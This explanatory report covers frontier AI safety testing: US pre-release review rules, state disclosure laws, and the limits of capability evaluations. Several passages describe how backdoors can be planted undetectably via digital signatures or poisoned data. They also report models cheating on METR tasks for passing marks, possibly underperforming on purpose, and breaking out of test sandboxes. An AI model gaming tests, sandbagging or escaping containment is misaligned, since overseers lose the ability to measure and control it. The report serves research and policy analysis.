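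The departments also had to design a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask whether its model is covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners". The government helps choose these partners, who get early access so they can strengthen the security of services such as power and water.

Developers of covered models have no legal duty to do anything, and the order explicitly rules out using this part of it to create a compulsory licence or permit. It deals only with cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone grow a dangerous virus would not be covered.

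The length of the access period was contentious. The White House abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). The May draft allowed the government up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The difference affects which tests are possible. Based on AISI's estimates of how long each kind takes, the government could do little more in 14 days than automated tests and some manual probing. Thirty days might be enough for red-teaming, but a new trial with people would be much easier to fit into 90.

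On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Wang (2026) noted in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the government had not released the document, the measures it would use or a starting date. Outsiders therefore could not tell what a model had to do to reach the threshold.

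CAISI has a smaller role in this process than one might expect from its record. The order mentions NIST, its parent agency, only as the channel through which the security agencies consult the Secretary of Commerce. The NSA, which does much of its work in secret, makes the decision, although CAISI, a civilian centre, already existed and had experience of publishing its results.

### Two bills that would make review compulsory

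Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and before releasing a substantially modified version. Developers would also have to share information about the model's training, safety tests and planned use. The NSA would look for abilities that could help with serious cyber-attacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

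The NSA would have 30 days for a review and could extend it by another 30. If it recommended changes, the developer would generally have to make them before release. If the NSA missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead with the release. This protects companies from indefinite delays, but developers could release models before an understaffed NSA finished reviewing them.

An earlier Senate bill would instead have created a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. Developers would have to give the programme their code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that refused could not deploy its system, and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day if it deployed it anyway.

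Under the Senate bill, however, a developer that took part would not need a particular test result. The bill leaves the design of a permanent system to a later plan from the department. The House bill gives the tester more influence over individual releases, because the NSA's findings can lead to changes the developer must make.

### State laws

States have moved faster than Congress, mainly by requiring disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most fully to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it sets and assesses capability thresholds. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It must also send California summaries of its assessments of risks from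 models used internally. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 mainly makes a company's own promises enforceable, at least until the company changes them. It does not prescribe particular tests or require an independent audit. A developer can still weaken the commitments in its framework, but doing so quietly is harder because it must publish any significant revision, with its reasons, within 30 days.

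New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which might have allowed a bad test result to block a release. After negotiations with the governor, the state adopted a version much closer to California's, which requires developers to publish frameworks and disclose assessments. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

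Two other California bills, introduced in 2025, deal with the people who check AI developers. As introduced, SB 813 would let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, but a certified developer would gain a defence against some lawsuits. This arrangement could create a conflict of interest, because developers might look for whichever body was easiest to satisfy. AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct, but it would not require developers to hire an auditor.

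### Should governments review models before release?

The main argument for compulsory review is that voluntary testing can miss the developers who most need it. A company that is rushing or has weak safeguards has little reason to invite inspectors. Virkkunen argues that competition is now so fierce that companies may release products without enough testing. Anthropic gave this pressure as its reason for no longer promising to pause alone, and a common rule would ease it. But such a rule applies only to developers within a government's jurisdiction, and people there can still download open-weight models from countries without one.

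Gottheimer adds that private testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. This argument is most convincing for weapons, where testers may need secret information to recognise a dangerous answer. It is less convincing for cyber capabilities, because outside experts have plenty of experience finding and exploiting software flaws.

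Companies' most obvious objection is the delay. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after its first warning about the Critical threshold. A 30-day review that began with the warning would have ended on 6 September, three days after the actual release, or on 6 October with the full extension. Reviewers who started that early would have had to examine the model before OpenAI had finished its safeguards, and might have needed to repeat some of their work. A delay can also harm security if it keeps a useful tool from people who defend computer networks, which is one reason to give some of them early access.

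A shortage of qualified staff may be a bigger obstacle. Before the Commission's powers took effect, only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Virkkunen acknowledges that models are becoming harder to evaluate and that good evaluation takes time and expertise. Compulsory review would add to the workload, because developers update their models often and each substantial change could require another review. An overstretched agency will either let models be released without adequate review or delay harmless models along with dangerous ones, depending on whether the law allows release before a late review is finished.

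Secrecy makes it hard to judge whether an agency evaluates models well. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the executive order for letting the NSA both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside check to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on AI developers for money, act as independent assessors, while government agencies keep the final decision. Adding these assessors would take extra time, but many of the centres already have the secure facilities and technical staff needed.

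There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, since published questions could end up in training data and some might help attackers. But these reasons don't apply to everything the US government has withheld. It could publish a general description of the threshold and the number of models it has assessed without revealing any of the questions.

Political influence is a further concern, because an agency that can hold back a release could use that power to help a favoured company or punish one that has criticised the government. The president appoints both the NSA director and the Secretary of Commerce. The Federation of American Scientists also points out that the government has not published criteria for choosing trusted partners, which get early access to the most advanced models.

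The Commission is a political body too, but it must follow a formal procedure before fining a developer. It has to notify the developer of its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a reply, and give access to the documents it relied on. An American review with the power to block releases would need similar protections.

On balance, the case for compulsory access is stronger than the case for compulsory approval. Access is worthwhile if a government learns something useful from the tests. Approval requires tests accurate enough to separate safe models from dangerous ones, because a false alarm blocks a useful product and a dangerous model that passes is released with official backing. The EU's combination of compulsory access and an emergency power to stop a release does not need tests this accurate. Its weakness is that the Commission may not examine a model until people are already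 using it.

### What reviewers learn about a model's training

Most of these systems focus on the model itself, but some would let reviewers ask about its training. The House bill would require information about training, and the Senate bill would let officials demand the training data. Under the regulation on its own evaluations, the Commission may ask to see items including weights, source code and hosting systems. The regulation does not name training data, but its list is open-ended, and the Commission can request documents about training under Article 91.

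The AI Office has asked whether embedded evaluators should see training data and receive advance notice of new training methods. Both would help them decide which abilities to test.

Data that someone adds after the review is harder to deal with. The House bill covers substantial modifications, but regulators would have to decide what counts as substantial. Under its 2025 guidelines, the Commission generally treats someone who modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples takes a tiny fraction of that. Someone could therefore use a small dataset to give an open-weight model a dangerous skill without taking on any duty to test it. The original developer would have to anticipate such changes when it tested the model before release.

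## What a test result can and cannot prove in principle

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that a model's success on a dangerous task is much stronger evidence that it can do the task than failure is that it can't. Barnett and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI.

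### Lower and upper bounds

A success on a test gives a lower bound on a model's ability. When GPT-6 Astra took full control of a hardened operating system, OpenAI learned that the model could do at least that, though not how much more it could do, and that its safeguards had to be strong enough for a model with that skill.

Even a success may be weak evidence of how a model would do on other tasks. A model that answers 60 per cent of the cybersecurity questions in a standard set will probably do about as well on further questions from the same set. But real attackers choose their own targets and methods, and may get much more out of the model than the score suggests. Ability is also only one part of risk, which depends on how likely and how severe the harm would be. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers have little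 guidance on how to estimate risk from a test score.

Failing a test does not set an upper bound on a model's ability. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may have failed to bring it out, and Barnett and Thiergart point out that there is no principled way to tell which. A better scaffold can improve the result without any change to the model. For example, a new scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on one class of software flaw from 5 to 100 per cent. Models can also learn from material in the prompt, so a model that narrowly fails at every step of a dangerous job may succeed once a user pastes in the right manual.

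A model's failure on a test can still be useful evidence, though not proof, that it lacks an ability. To take invented figures, suppose experts think there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model can do some dangerous task. A failure lowers that chance to about 2 per cent if their tests would reveal the ability nine times out of ten, but only to about 15 per cent if they would reveal it three times out of ten. The value of a failure therefore depends on how often the tests would detect an ability that is really there, which testers seldom know.

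### What 300 failures show

Repeating a test reduces only one kind of uncertainty. Suppose a model attempts a task 300 times and never succeeds. If its true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of 300 failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.01, so the 95 per cent upper limit on the success rate is about 1 per cent. When a model never succeeds, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick approximation of this limit.

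A success rate of 1 per cent can still be dangerous, because an attacker who can try 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. To bring the upper limit on the success rate down to 0.01 per cent, testers would need about 30,000 trials without a success.

The trials must also be independent, and they often are not. If testers set 30 tasks and let the model try each one ten times, all ten attempts at a task may fail for the same reason. In the worst case, the 300 attempts provide only as much information as 30 independent ones, and the upper limit is about 10 per cent.

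Above all, the limit applies only to tasks like those tested, attempted with the same prompts and tools. Running more trials makes the estimate for those tasks more precise but can't correct for differences between the tasks and a real attack.

### Warning signs may come too late

Many company policies also rely on tests to predict what the next model will be able to do. Developers look for precursor capabilities, weaker abilities that they expect to appear before a dangerous one. If a model lacks the precursors, they assume they can safely continue training for a while.

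Testing for precursors gives warning only if the precursors appear first and the developer tests often enough to notice them. Barnett and Thiergart describe how each condition can fail. The gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability may be shorter than the interval between tests. When Anthropic extended its testing interval from three months to six, it doubled the gap it needed for a timely warning. A precursor and a dangerous ability may also have a common cause and arrive together, in which case even constant testing would give no warning. Better algorithms or elicitation methods can produce both at once without more computing power for training.

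New training data might have the same effect, since it can teach a model a specialised skill without first improving the general skills that testers track. For example, a developer that adds a large set of laboratory records to its training data could not assume that the last model's low biology scores still apply.

A missed warning does less damage when the danger is misuse, because the developer can still test the finished model and keep it from the public. But if a model might act harmfully on its own initiative, the danger could begin during training or internal use, before the final tests.

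### Assumptions that developers would have to declare

Since every conclusion from a failed attempt rests on assumptions, Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, want regulators to make developers publish and defend them. They list ten, which they describe as a partial list. The first three apply to a model that already exists:

1. The testers have considered every way in which the model could cause serious harm.
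2. A model that fails the stand-in task cannot do the dangerous task by another route.
3. The testers have brought out the model's abilities fully enough for the threat in question.

The other seven apply to predictions about future models:

4. The testers have considered the new threats that the next models could bring.
5. The stand-in tasks are a good measure of the precursor capabilities.
6. A model cannot gain the dangerous ability without first gaining the precursors.
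7. The testers have brought out the precursor capabilities fully.
8. The gap between precursor and danger, measured in training compute, is large enough for the testers to catch the precursor in time.
9. The testers track everything that could raise capability, including data quality and changes in training methods.
10. The testers can turn all this into accurate forecasts.

Under the proposal, outside experts would review the developer's justifications, and development would stop if the experts found these inadequate. Barnett and Thiergart think the first three assumptions could be justified for misuse, given enough effort. They see no way to justify several of the others at present, including the necessity of precursors and the size of the gap. A regulator that applied the rule strictly would therefore have to halt frontier development now. Some people would welcome that result, but others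 would see it as a reason to require only the declaration, which would still show outsiders where a company's argument is weak.

Only the ninth assumption explicitly mentions training data. The list has no separate entry for contamination or for data added after the test.

### A rare trigger and a million prompts

A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present in the input. Suppose one random prompt in a billion contains the trigger, and testers try a million. The chance that at least one contains it is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.1 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance of finding the trigger, they would need about three billion prompts.

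If a model shows no bad behaviour in a million random prompts, testers can correctly report that the behaviour appears in fewer than about three such prompts in a million. But someone who planted a trigger for that behaviour can type it in every time. A low average rate is therefore reassuring about accidents but provides almost no evidence about the risk from an attacker who knows which input to use.

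### The undetectable-backdoor theorem

Real testers can do better than random prompts by choosing each question based on earlier answers. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that even this can fail. In their example, a bank pays an untrusted company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to approve or reject loan applications. The company hides a way to get any application approved by making tiny changes to details such as the last digits of the amount.

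The theorem about testing by queries assumes that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them. Under this assumption, a malicious trainer can add a backdoor to a classifier produced by any training procedure, and no efficient tester who can only submit inputs and read the outputs can distinguish the altered classifier from the original. A tester is efficient if its running time does not grow explosively as the problem gets larger. A tester with unlimited time could find the backdoor by trying everything.

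The construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone with the matching public key can check. The trainer builds a check into the model that tests whether one part of each input is a valid signature for another part. For ordinary inputs the signature is invalid, and the model gives its normal answer. To use the backdoor, an attacker with the secret key adjusts the input slightly to make the signature valid, and the check then overrides the normal answer.

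Finding even one input on which the two models differ would amount to forging a signature. The bank could therefore run any feasible number of tests, however cleverly chosen, and the results would look just like those from a model without the backdoor. Seeing some backdoored applications would not help the bank create a new one either.

The theorem shows that a trainer who controls the whole process could build such a backdoor. It does not show that any real model has one, or how often anyone has built one. It concerns classifiers rather than models that write long answers. The signature construction is also not designed to hide the checking mechanism from someone who can read the model's weights, so an inspector might find it there.

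In a separate result, Goldwasser and colleagues planted backdoors that stay hidden even from a tester who has all the weights and the training data. The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers used to set up the network. The proof relies on different cryptographic assumptions and covers small networks with one hidden layer. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the idea to some deeper networks with restricted designs.

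### Backdoors that come from data

An outsider who plants documents in a company's training data has much less control than the malicious trainer in the theorem. Goldwasser and colleagues suspected that backdoors planted this way would probably not meet their strict definition of undetectable, because existing defences look for the statistical traces that poisoned data leaves.

In the preprint *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) offers a related proof about attacks in which the secret rule for recognising triggers reaches the model only through the labels of the poisoned examples (the answers attached to them). If training can teach the model this rule from those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard for any efficient learner, the attacker cannot install it.

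Kaneko tested this on four language models, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the secret rule depended on the number in a single position, the attacker's models recognised triggers with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions reached 85 to 93 per cent. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, both had about 50 per cent accuracy, no better than guessing.

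This helps a defender who already has a good sample of triggers, perhaps after an attack, but not a pre-release tester who has never seen a trigger and doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor. Kaneko states that the result concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting that it exists.

### Removal without detection

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it, much as people wash their hands without first looking for germs. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea from an older method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program for adding numbers gives wrong answers to a small share of sums. To find *x* + *y*, a user can pick a random number *u*, have the program compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then have it add the two results. By repeating this with different values of *u* and taking the most common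 answer, the user can usually get the correct sum without knowing which sums are faulty.

The same trick can disarm a backdoor that affects particular inputs if the correct answers have enough mathematical structure. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for answers that are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or one of a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. They call their evidence preliminary. Nobody has shown that the answers people want from a language model have this kind of structure, and there is no obvious way to split a question about computer security into random parts and add up the replies.

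Another option is to check the training process instead of the model. The 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors discusses how a trainer could prove that it ran an agreed algorithm. The client would also have to verify the random numbers used in training, and producing the proof takes much more computing than the training itself. The proof would not show that the agreed data were harmless.

### Five ways a danger from data can escape a test

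Backdoors are only one way in which training data can create a danger that a test of the finished model misses. There are at least five:

1. Nobody tries the trigger. Someone plants examples that teach the model to misbehave when it meets a certain phrase, as researchers have done with language models. Testers who never enter the phrase see an ordinary model.

2. Nobody thinks to test the subject. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a language model that also learns from genomic data and can spot biological threats that people have missed. Anyone who asked the right question might find the ability, but the testers' list has no such question.

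3. A user supplies the missing data later. A developer removes virology papers before training, and the test correctly finds that the model knows little virology. A user then adds the papers through fine-tuning, or puts them in the prompt.

4. The training data contain the test. A model that has seen a set of harmful requests together with model refusals may refuse those requests and comply with similar ones. Contamination can also inflate an older model's score on a capability test, so that a more dangerous successor appears to be no improvement.

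5. Someone uses the same dataset to train another model. The first model may be too small to learn much from the dangerous material, and it passes its test. A larger or more specialised model trained on the same data could learn far more, and perhaps nobody tests it.

In the third and fifth cases, the testers may have made no mistake. Their result is correct for the model they tested, but the danger appears in a different model.

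### Beating attackers instead of proving safety

A defender of capability evaluations can accept nearly all of this and reply that regulators don't need proof to prevent misuse, only testers who can get more out of a model than any plausible attacker can. If a skilled team with better access cannot make the model help with an attack, a criminal group probably can't either. Testing can also measure an ability without identifying its source, as when hacking tests revealed Mythos Preview's skill, whose origin people still dispute.

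Barnett and Thiergart accept this argument in principle for misuse. Testers can have advantages that attackers lack, such as a low-refusal version of the model and permission to fine-tune it. These advantages disappear if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them. A state with large resources and secret expertise may also outmatch the testers. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that existing evaluations missed important threats or failed to bring out models' full abilities.

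The reply is much weaker when the danger is a model that acts on its own. Testers then have to bring out everything the model can do, not just what a human attacker could get from it. If the model underperforms on purpose, fine-tuning may bring out a skill that people can demonstrate to it, but testers have no examples of skills that humans lack.

For misuse, the reply works well against contamination, because testers can write new questions and keep them private. OpenAI did something similar when it rebuilt its exploit test around recently disclosed flaws. The reply also works fairly well for a subject nobody thought to test, because testers only need to imagine the dangers that a plausible attacker would find, and a varied group of experts can cover many of them. But attackers have years to explore a released model, while testers often have weeks.

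If users could train a model on data it lacks, a failed test is good evidence that the model lacks a dangerous ability only if the testers add that data first. They can fine-tune the model on material an attacker could obtain and measure how much ability returns, as researchers have done with models whose training data was filtered. This is especially important for open-weight models, because the developer cannot withdraw copies already downloaded. But testers cannot use a dataset that doesn't exist yet, so a later release of dangerous data could make an old result useless.

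The reply mostly fails when someone has planted a trigger. An attacker who doesn't know the trigger has to search for it as the testers do, and good testers may be better at searching, but the person who planted it needs no skill to use it. Testers may be able to find the backdoor if they have access to the weights or the training data, but they are unlikely to find it by asking the model more questions.

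Even skilled testing of one model does not protect against someone reusing its dataset to train another, unless somebody also tests the second model. A smaller specialist model trained on the same data might fall below the EU's computing threshold and never face a compulsory evaluation. To close this gap, a regulator would have to find and test every model trained on the dangerous data, or control access to it.

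## Tests of finished models

Testers have got their clearest results in hacking, because a simulated attack either works or fails and nobody has to judge the quality of an answer. AISI built a practice network on which a complete attack takes 32 steps. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a version saved later in development completed it in 6 of 10.

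AISI cannot be sure from so few attempts that the newer version is better. If both versions were equally good, nine successes in 20 attempts would split at least this unevenly between them by chance about 37 per cent of the time. But the three successes in April had already shown that a model could carry out a long attack from start to finish. The main doubt is whether the test is realistic, because a practice network contains weaknesses that its builders put there, while a real one may have a skilled team defending it.

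Work on real software removes some of that doubt. Mozilla has used successive Claude models throughout 2026 to look for flaws in its Firefox browser. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, according to Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead, Claude Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1. Mozilla works closely with Anthropic, so it is not neutral, but its engineers can check each reported flaw against the code.

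Results like these have changed how companies release models. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, and OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced hacking functions to a small group. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a later model that the company released to the public only with extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity.

Tests can also give some reassurance. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR there is now fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of some very long-term goal. He also said it is very difficult to learn much from test results about settings that testers did not try.

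### How much depends on the tester

In 2024, better tools and repeated attempts raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on one class of software flaw from 5 to 100 per cent. In the tasks, from Meta's CyberSecEval 2 security tests, the model had to find an input that makes a program write past the end of a block of memory. Google's Project Naptime gave the model tools like those a human researcher uses, including a debugger and a way to run code. Its score rose to 71 per cent with these tools, and to 100 per cent when it was also allowed repeated attempts.

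Repeated attempts help an attacker only if the attacker can tell which one worked. With this kind of flaw that is easy, because the program crashes. Somebody following a model's advice in a laboratory would have to run an experiment to check each answer, so many wrong attempts would use up time and materials. A hacking test that allows only one attempt is therefore more likely to understate the danger than a biology test with the same limit.

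The post *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends that developers show their scaffold works at least as well as an established public one. It accepts weaker efforts on early models, provided that the developer tests thoroughly by the time a model becomes dangerous. But a developer who has used only weak tests may not notice when that happens.

Thorough elicitation takes time, and outside evaluators seldom get much. According to NPR, SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed with OpenAI to have five business days with Astra before its release. SecureBio cut the scope of its assessment and then received only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

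Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators who have three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests, build their own scaffolds or repeat a test that went wrong. These evaluators have to rely on existing question sets and simple prompting, which tend to reveal only obvious problems.

Small decisions can affect a score even when testers have plenty of time. Anthropic published advice on this in *Building strong safety evaluations* on 13 November 2026. The advice concerns tests of whether a model does the right thing when given a particular input, which Anthropic distinguishes from tests of specific capabilities, but several of its warnings apply to both. Results can depend on whether questions are multiple-choice and how the testers arrange the answers, according to Ryan in *Anthropic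 Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

The length of the conversation also matters. A model may refuse a harmful request at first but comply after several follow-up questions. If each turn had an independent 5 per cent chance of producing a harmful answer, a test of single questions would record a 5 per cent failure rate, but a user who continued for ten turns would have a 40 per cent chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Business Standard reports that Anthropic therefore has a second AI model play the user, and the tested model fails if any reply in the conversation is inappropriate.

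Anthropic also warns against trusting AI judges too easily. A judge may rate a reply as safe because it contains a warning, even though it also contains harmful instructions. Comparing the judge's ratings with those of human experts can expose this, but it takes time from specialists who are already in short supply for evaluations.

### When a test becomes too easy

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, publishes one of the best-known measures of AI progress, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50 per cent success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. METR gives a model many tasks of known length, fits a curve to its successes and failures, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

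The estimates are imprecise. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. The horizon falls to about 70 minutes if METR requires success 80 per cent of the time.

Time-horizon estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set of tasks and new testing software. The models had not changed, but METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026).

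A bigger problem arises when a model can do nearly every task in the set. The curve then crosses 50 per cent at a length beyond that of most of the tasks, so the estimate depends on a handful of results on the longest ones. METR says on its tracker page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

GPT-5.6 Sol went past that limit. In June 2026 METR gave three estimates for the model: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which Sol had cheated by getting a passing mark without doing the task as intended. The estimate is higher if these attempts count as successes rather than failures. METR did not consider the figures robust. If the threshold at a gate had been 40 hours, whether Sol passed would have depended entirely on the scoring rule.

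METR has since added longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, gives the new results. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, this third-hand figure for Astra lies between the two lower values for Sol, an older model. The June estimates were too far apart to show whether the newer model was better.

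The new set also includes work that cannot be marked automatically. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results suggest that a time horizon based on tasks with a clear right answer overstates how much of a researcher's job a model can take over. The gap between performance in tests and in real use is probably smaller for hacking, because an attacker can usually see whether an attack has worked.

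Other tests have the same problem. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no CoT time horizon* reports Astra's results on 37 tests of what it can do without first writing out its reasoning. It scored at least 98 per cent on ten, while GPT-5.5 had reached the ceiling on four. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can produce working attacks, and Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* describes that test as essentially saturated for Mythos 5.2 as well. However, Mythos 5.2 solved only 341 of the 869 tasks in ExploitGym, though not all are solvable.

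A test on which every new model gets full marks can still justify safeguards, since it confirms that the models have the skill being tested. But it cannot show whether the next model is more dangerous or support a higher threshold. Developers need harder tests before models get full marks on the existing ones, and the hardest tasks take the longest to write and check.

### Before or after safeguards

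The version of a model that testers receive may affect the results as much as their skill does. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) showed why in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, which tested four models from 2024. They could not get versions without safeguards, so they measured each model's knowledge with chemistry questions harmless enough not to trigger the filters. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

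OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70 to 75 per cent of the knowledge questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15 per cent. A test of knowledge alone would have rated the two as equally dangerous. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro would have matched o1 on a test of compliance alone, although it knew much less chemistry and would have been less dangerous if its refusals had failed. The study used harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, so it is better as a demonstration of the method than as a measure of those models' real risk.

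Developers now often test several versions of a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 includes tests of the model as an agent without the extra safeguards used in production. Without them, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, so the finished product relies heavily on those safeguards for protection. Anthropic used a low-refusal version of the model for a test of covert influence campaigns.

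Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two models have the same weights. Testing Fable 5.2 with its filters on is as poor a way to judge the underlying model as testing Fable 5 was.

Tests with safeguards in place also go out of date sooner than tests of the model itself, because a developer can readjust a filter at any time without retraining the model. In early use, Anthropic recorded about 55 per cent fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. The company says the new filters are just as robust, but a test of the old ones could not have shown that. Evaluators therefore need to repeat tests with safeguards more often.

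Outside testers may also get an unfinished model. According to Zvi, METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. If the early version fails a task, the released one will probably fail it too, so the test is unlikely to understate the released model's capabilities. Results about behaviour are less useful, because later training may have changed how the model acts.

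Testing without safeguards is risky because a capable model may reach systems outside the test environment. After such incidents, Anthropic temporarily stopped many evaluations that gave models internet access, according to Ryan. It added live monitoring to tests that still need a connection. These precautions protect outsiders but make it harder to test a model under the conditions in which people will use it.

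### What outside evaluators can see

An evaluator with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings and some ability to train it further. White-box access lets evaluators examine and change everything inside the model. Charnock and colleagues combine these types of access with different amounts of information and time to define three access levels, which they match to the standards in the EU's Code of Practice.

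| Access level | What evaluators can do with the model | What they learn about its training data | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts, read its reasoning, switch filters off, and test low-refusal versions and earlier checkpoints | Topics and sources the developer left out, dual-use topics it included, and the subjects of fine-tuning and safety training | At least 20 business days |
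| AL2 | Also fine-tune it on their own data, and see how likely it was to choose each word | The same as AL1 | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Also inspect and alter its internal states, and set their own training objective | A detailed breakdown of the datasets, and how the developer selected and filtered them | More than 20 business days |

All three levels include some information about training data, but only AL3 includes a detailed account. When Charnock and colleagues published their scheme in January 2026, they had found no frontier company that disclosed more about its data than AL1 requires.

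Even a list of topics can help evaluators choose what to test, but it cannot show how much dangerous material got past the developer's filters. Charnock and colleagues include estimates of that amount in an intermediate category of disclosure, but their AL2 does not call for them.

Information about data cannot replace access to the model. Charnock and colleagues argue that backdoors will be very hard to find from the outside, even if evaluators have the full dataset, and easier to find with white-box access. Evaluators need at least the fine-tuning access in AL2 to test the effect of data that a user might add later.

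Companies have reasons to be careful, since evaluators with deep access could leak trade secrets, steal weights or pass on ways around the filters. Evaluators who work for several developers may also unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with methods common in other industries, such as confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and supervised work on company premises. They consider AL2 feasible for frontier companies now. White-box access would be a larger step, since they found no case of external evaluators trying it on a closed model.

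An evaluator with wider access to a developer can estimate how fast its models are improving, as METR did at Anthropic in autumn 2026. Between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic gave METR data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's best estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports.

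With that access, METR reached a more worrying conclusion than Anthropic had. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which works as an early warning. In November Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold, because of the progress it expected from future models.

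Outsiders can check little of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic made such cuts, so readers at least know that the evidence is missing.

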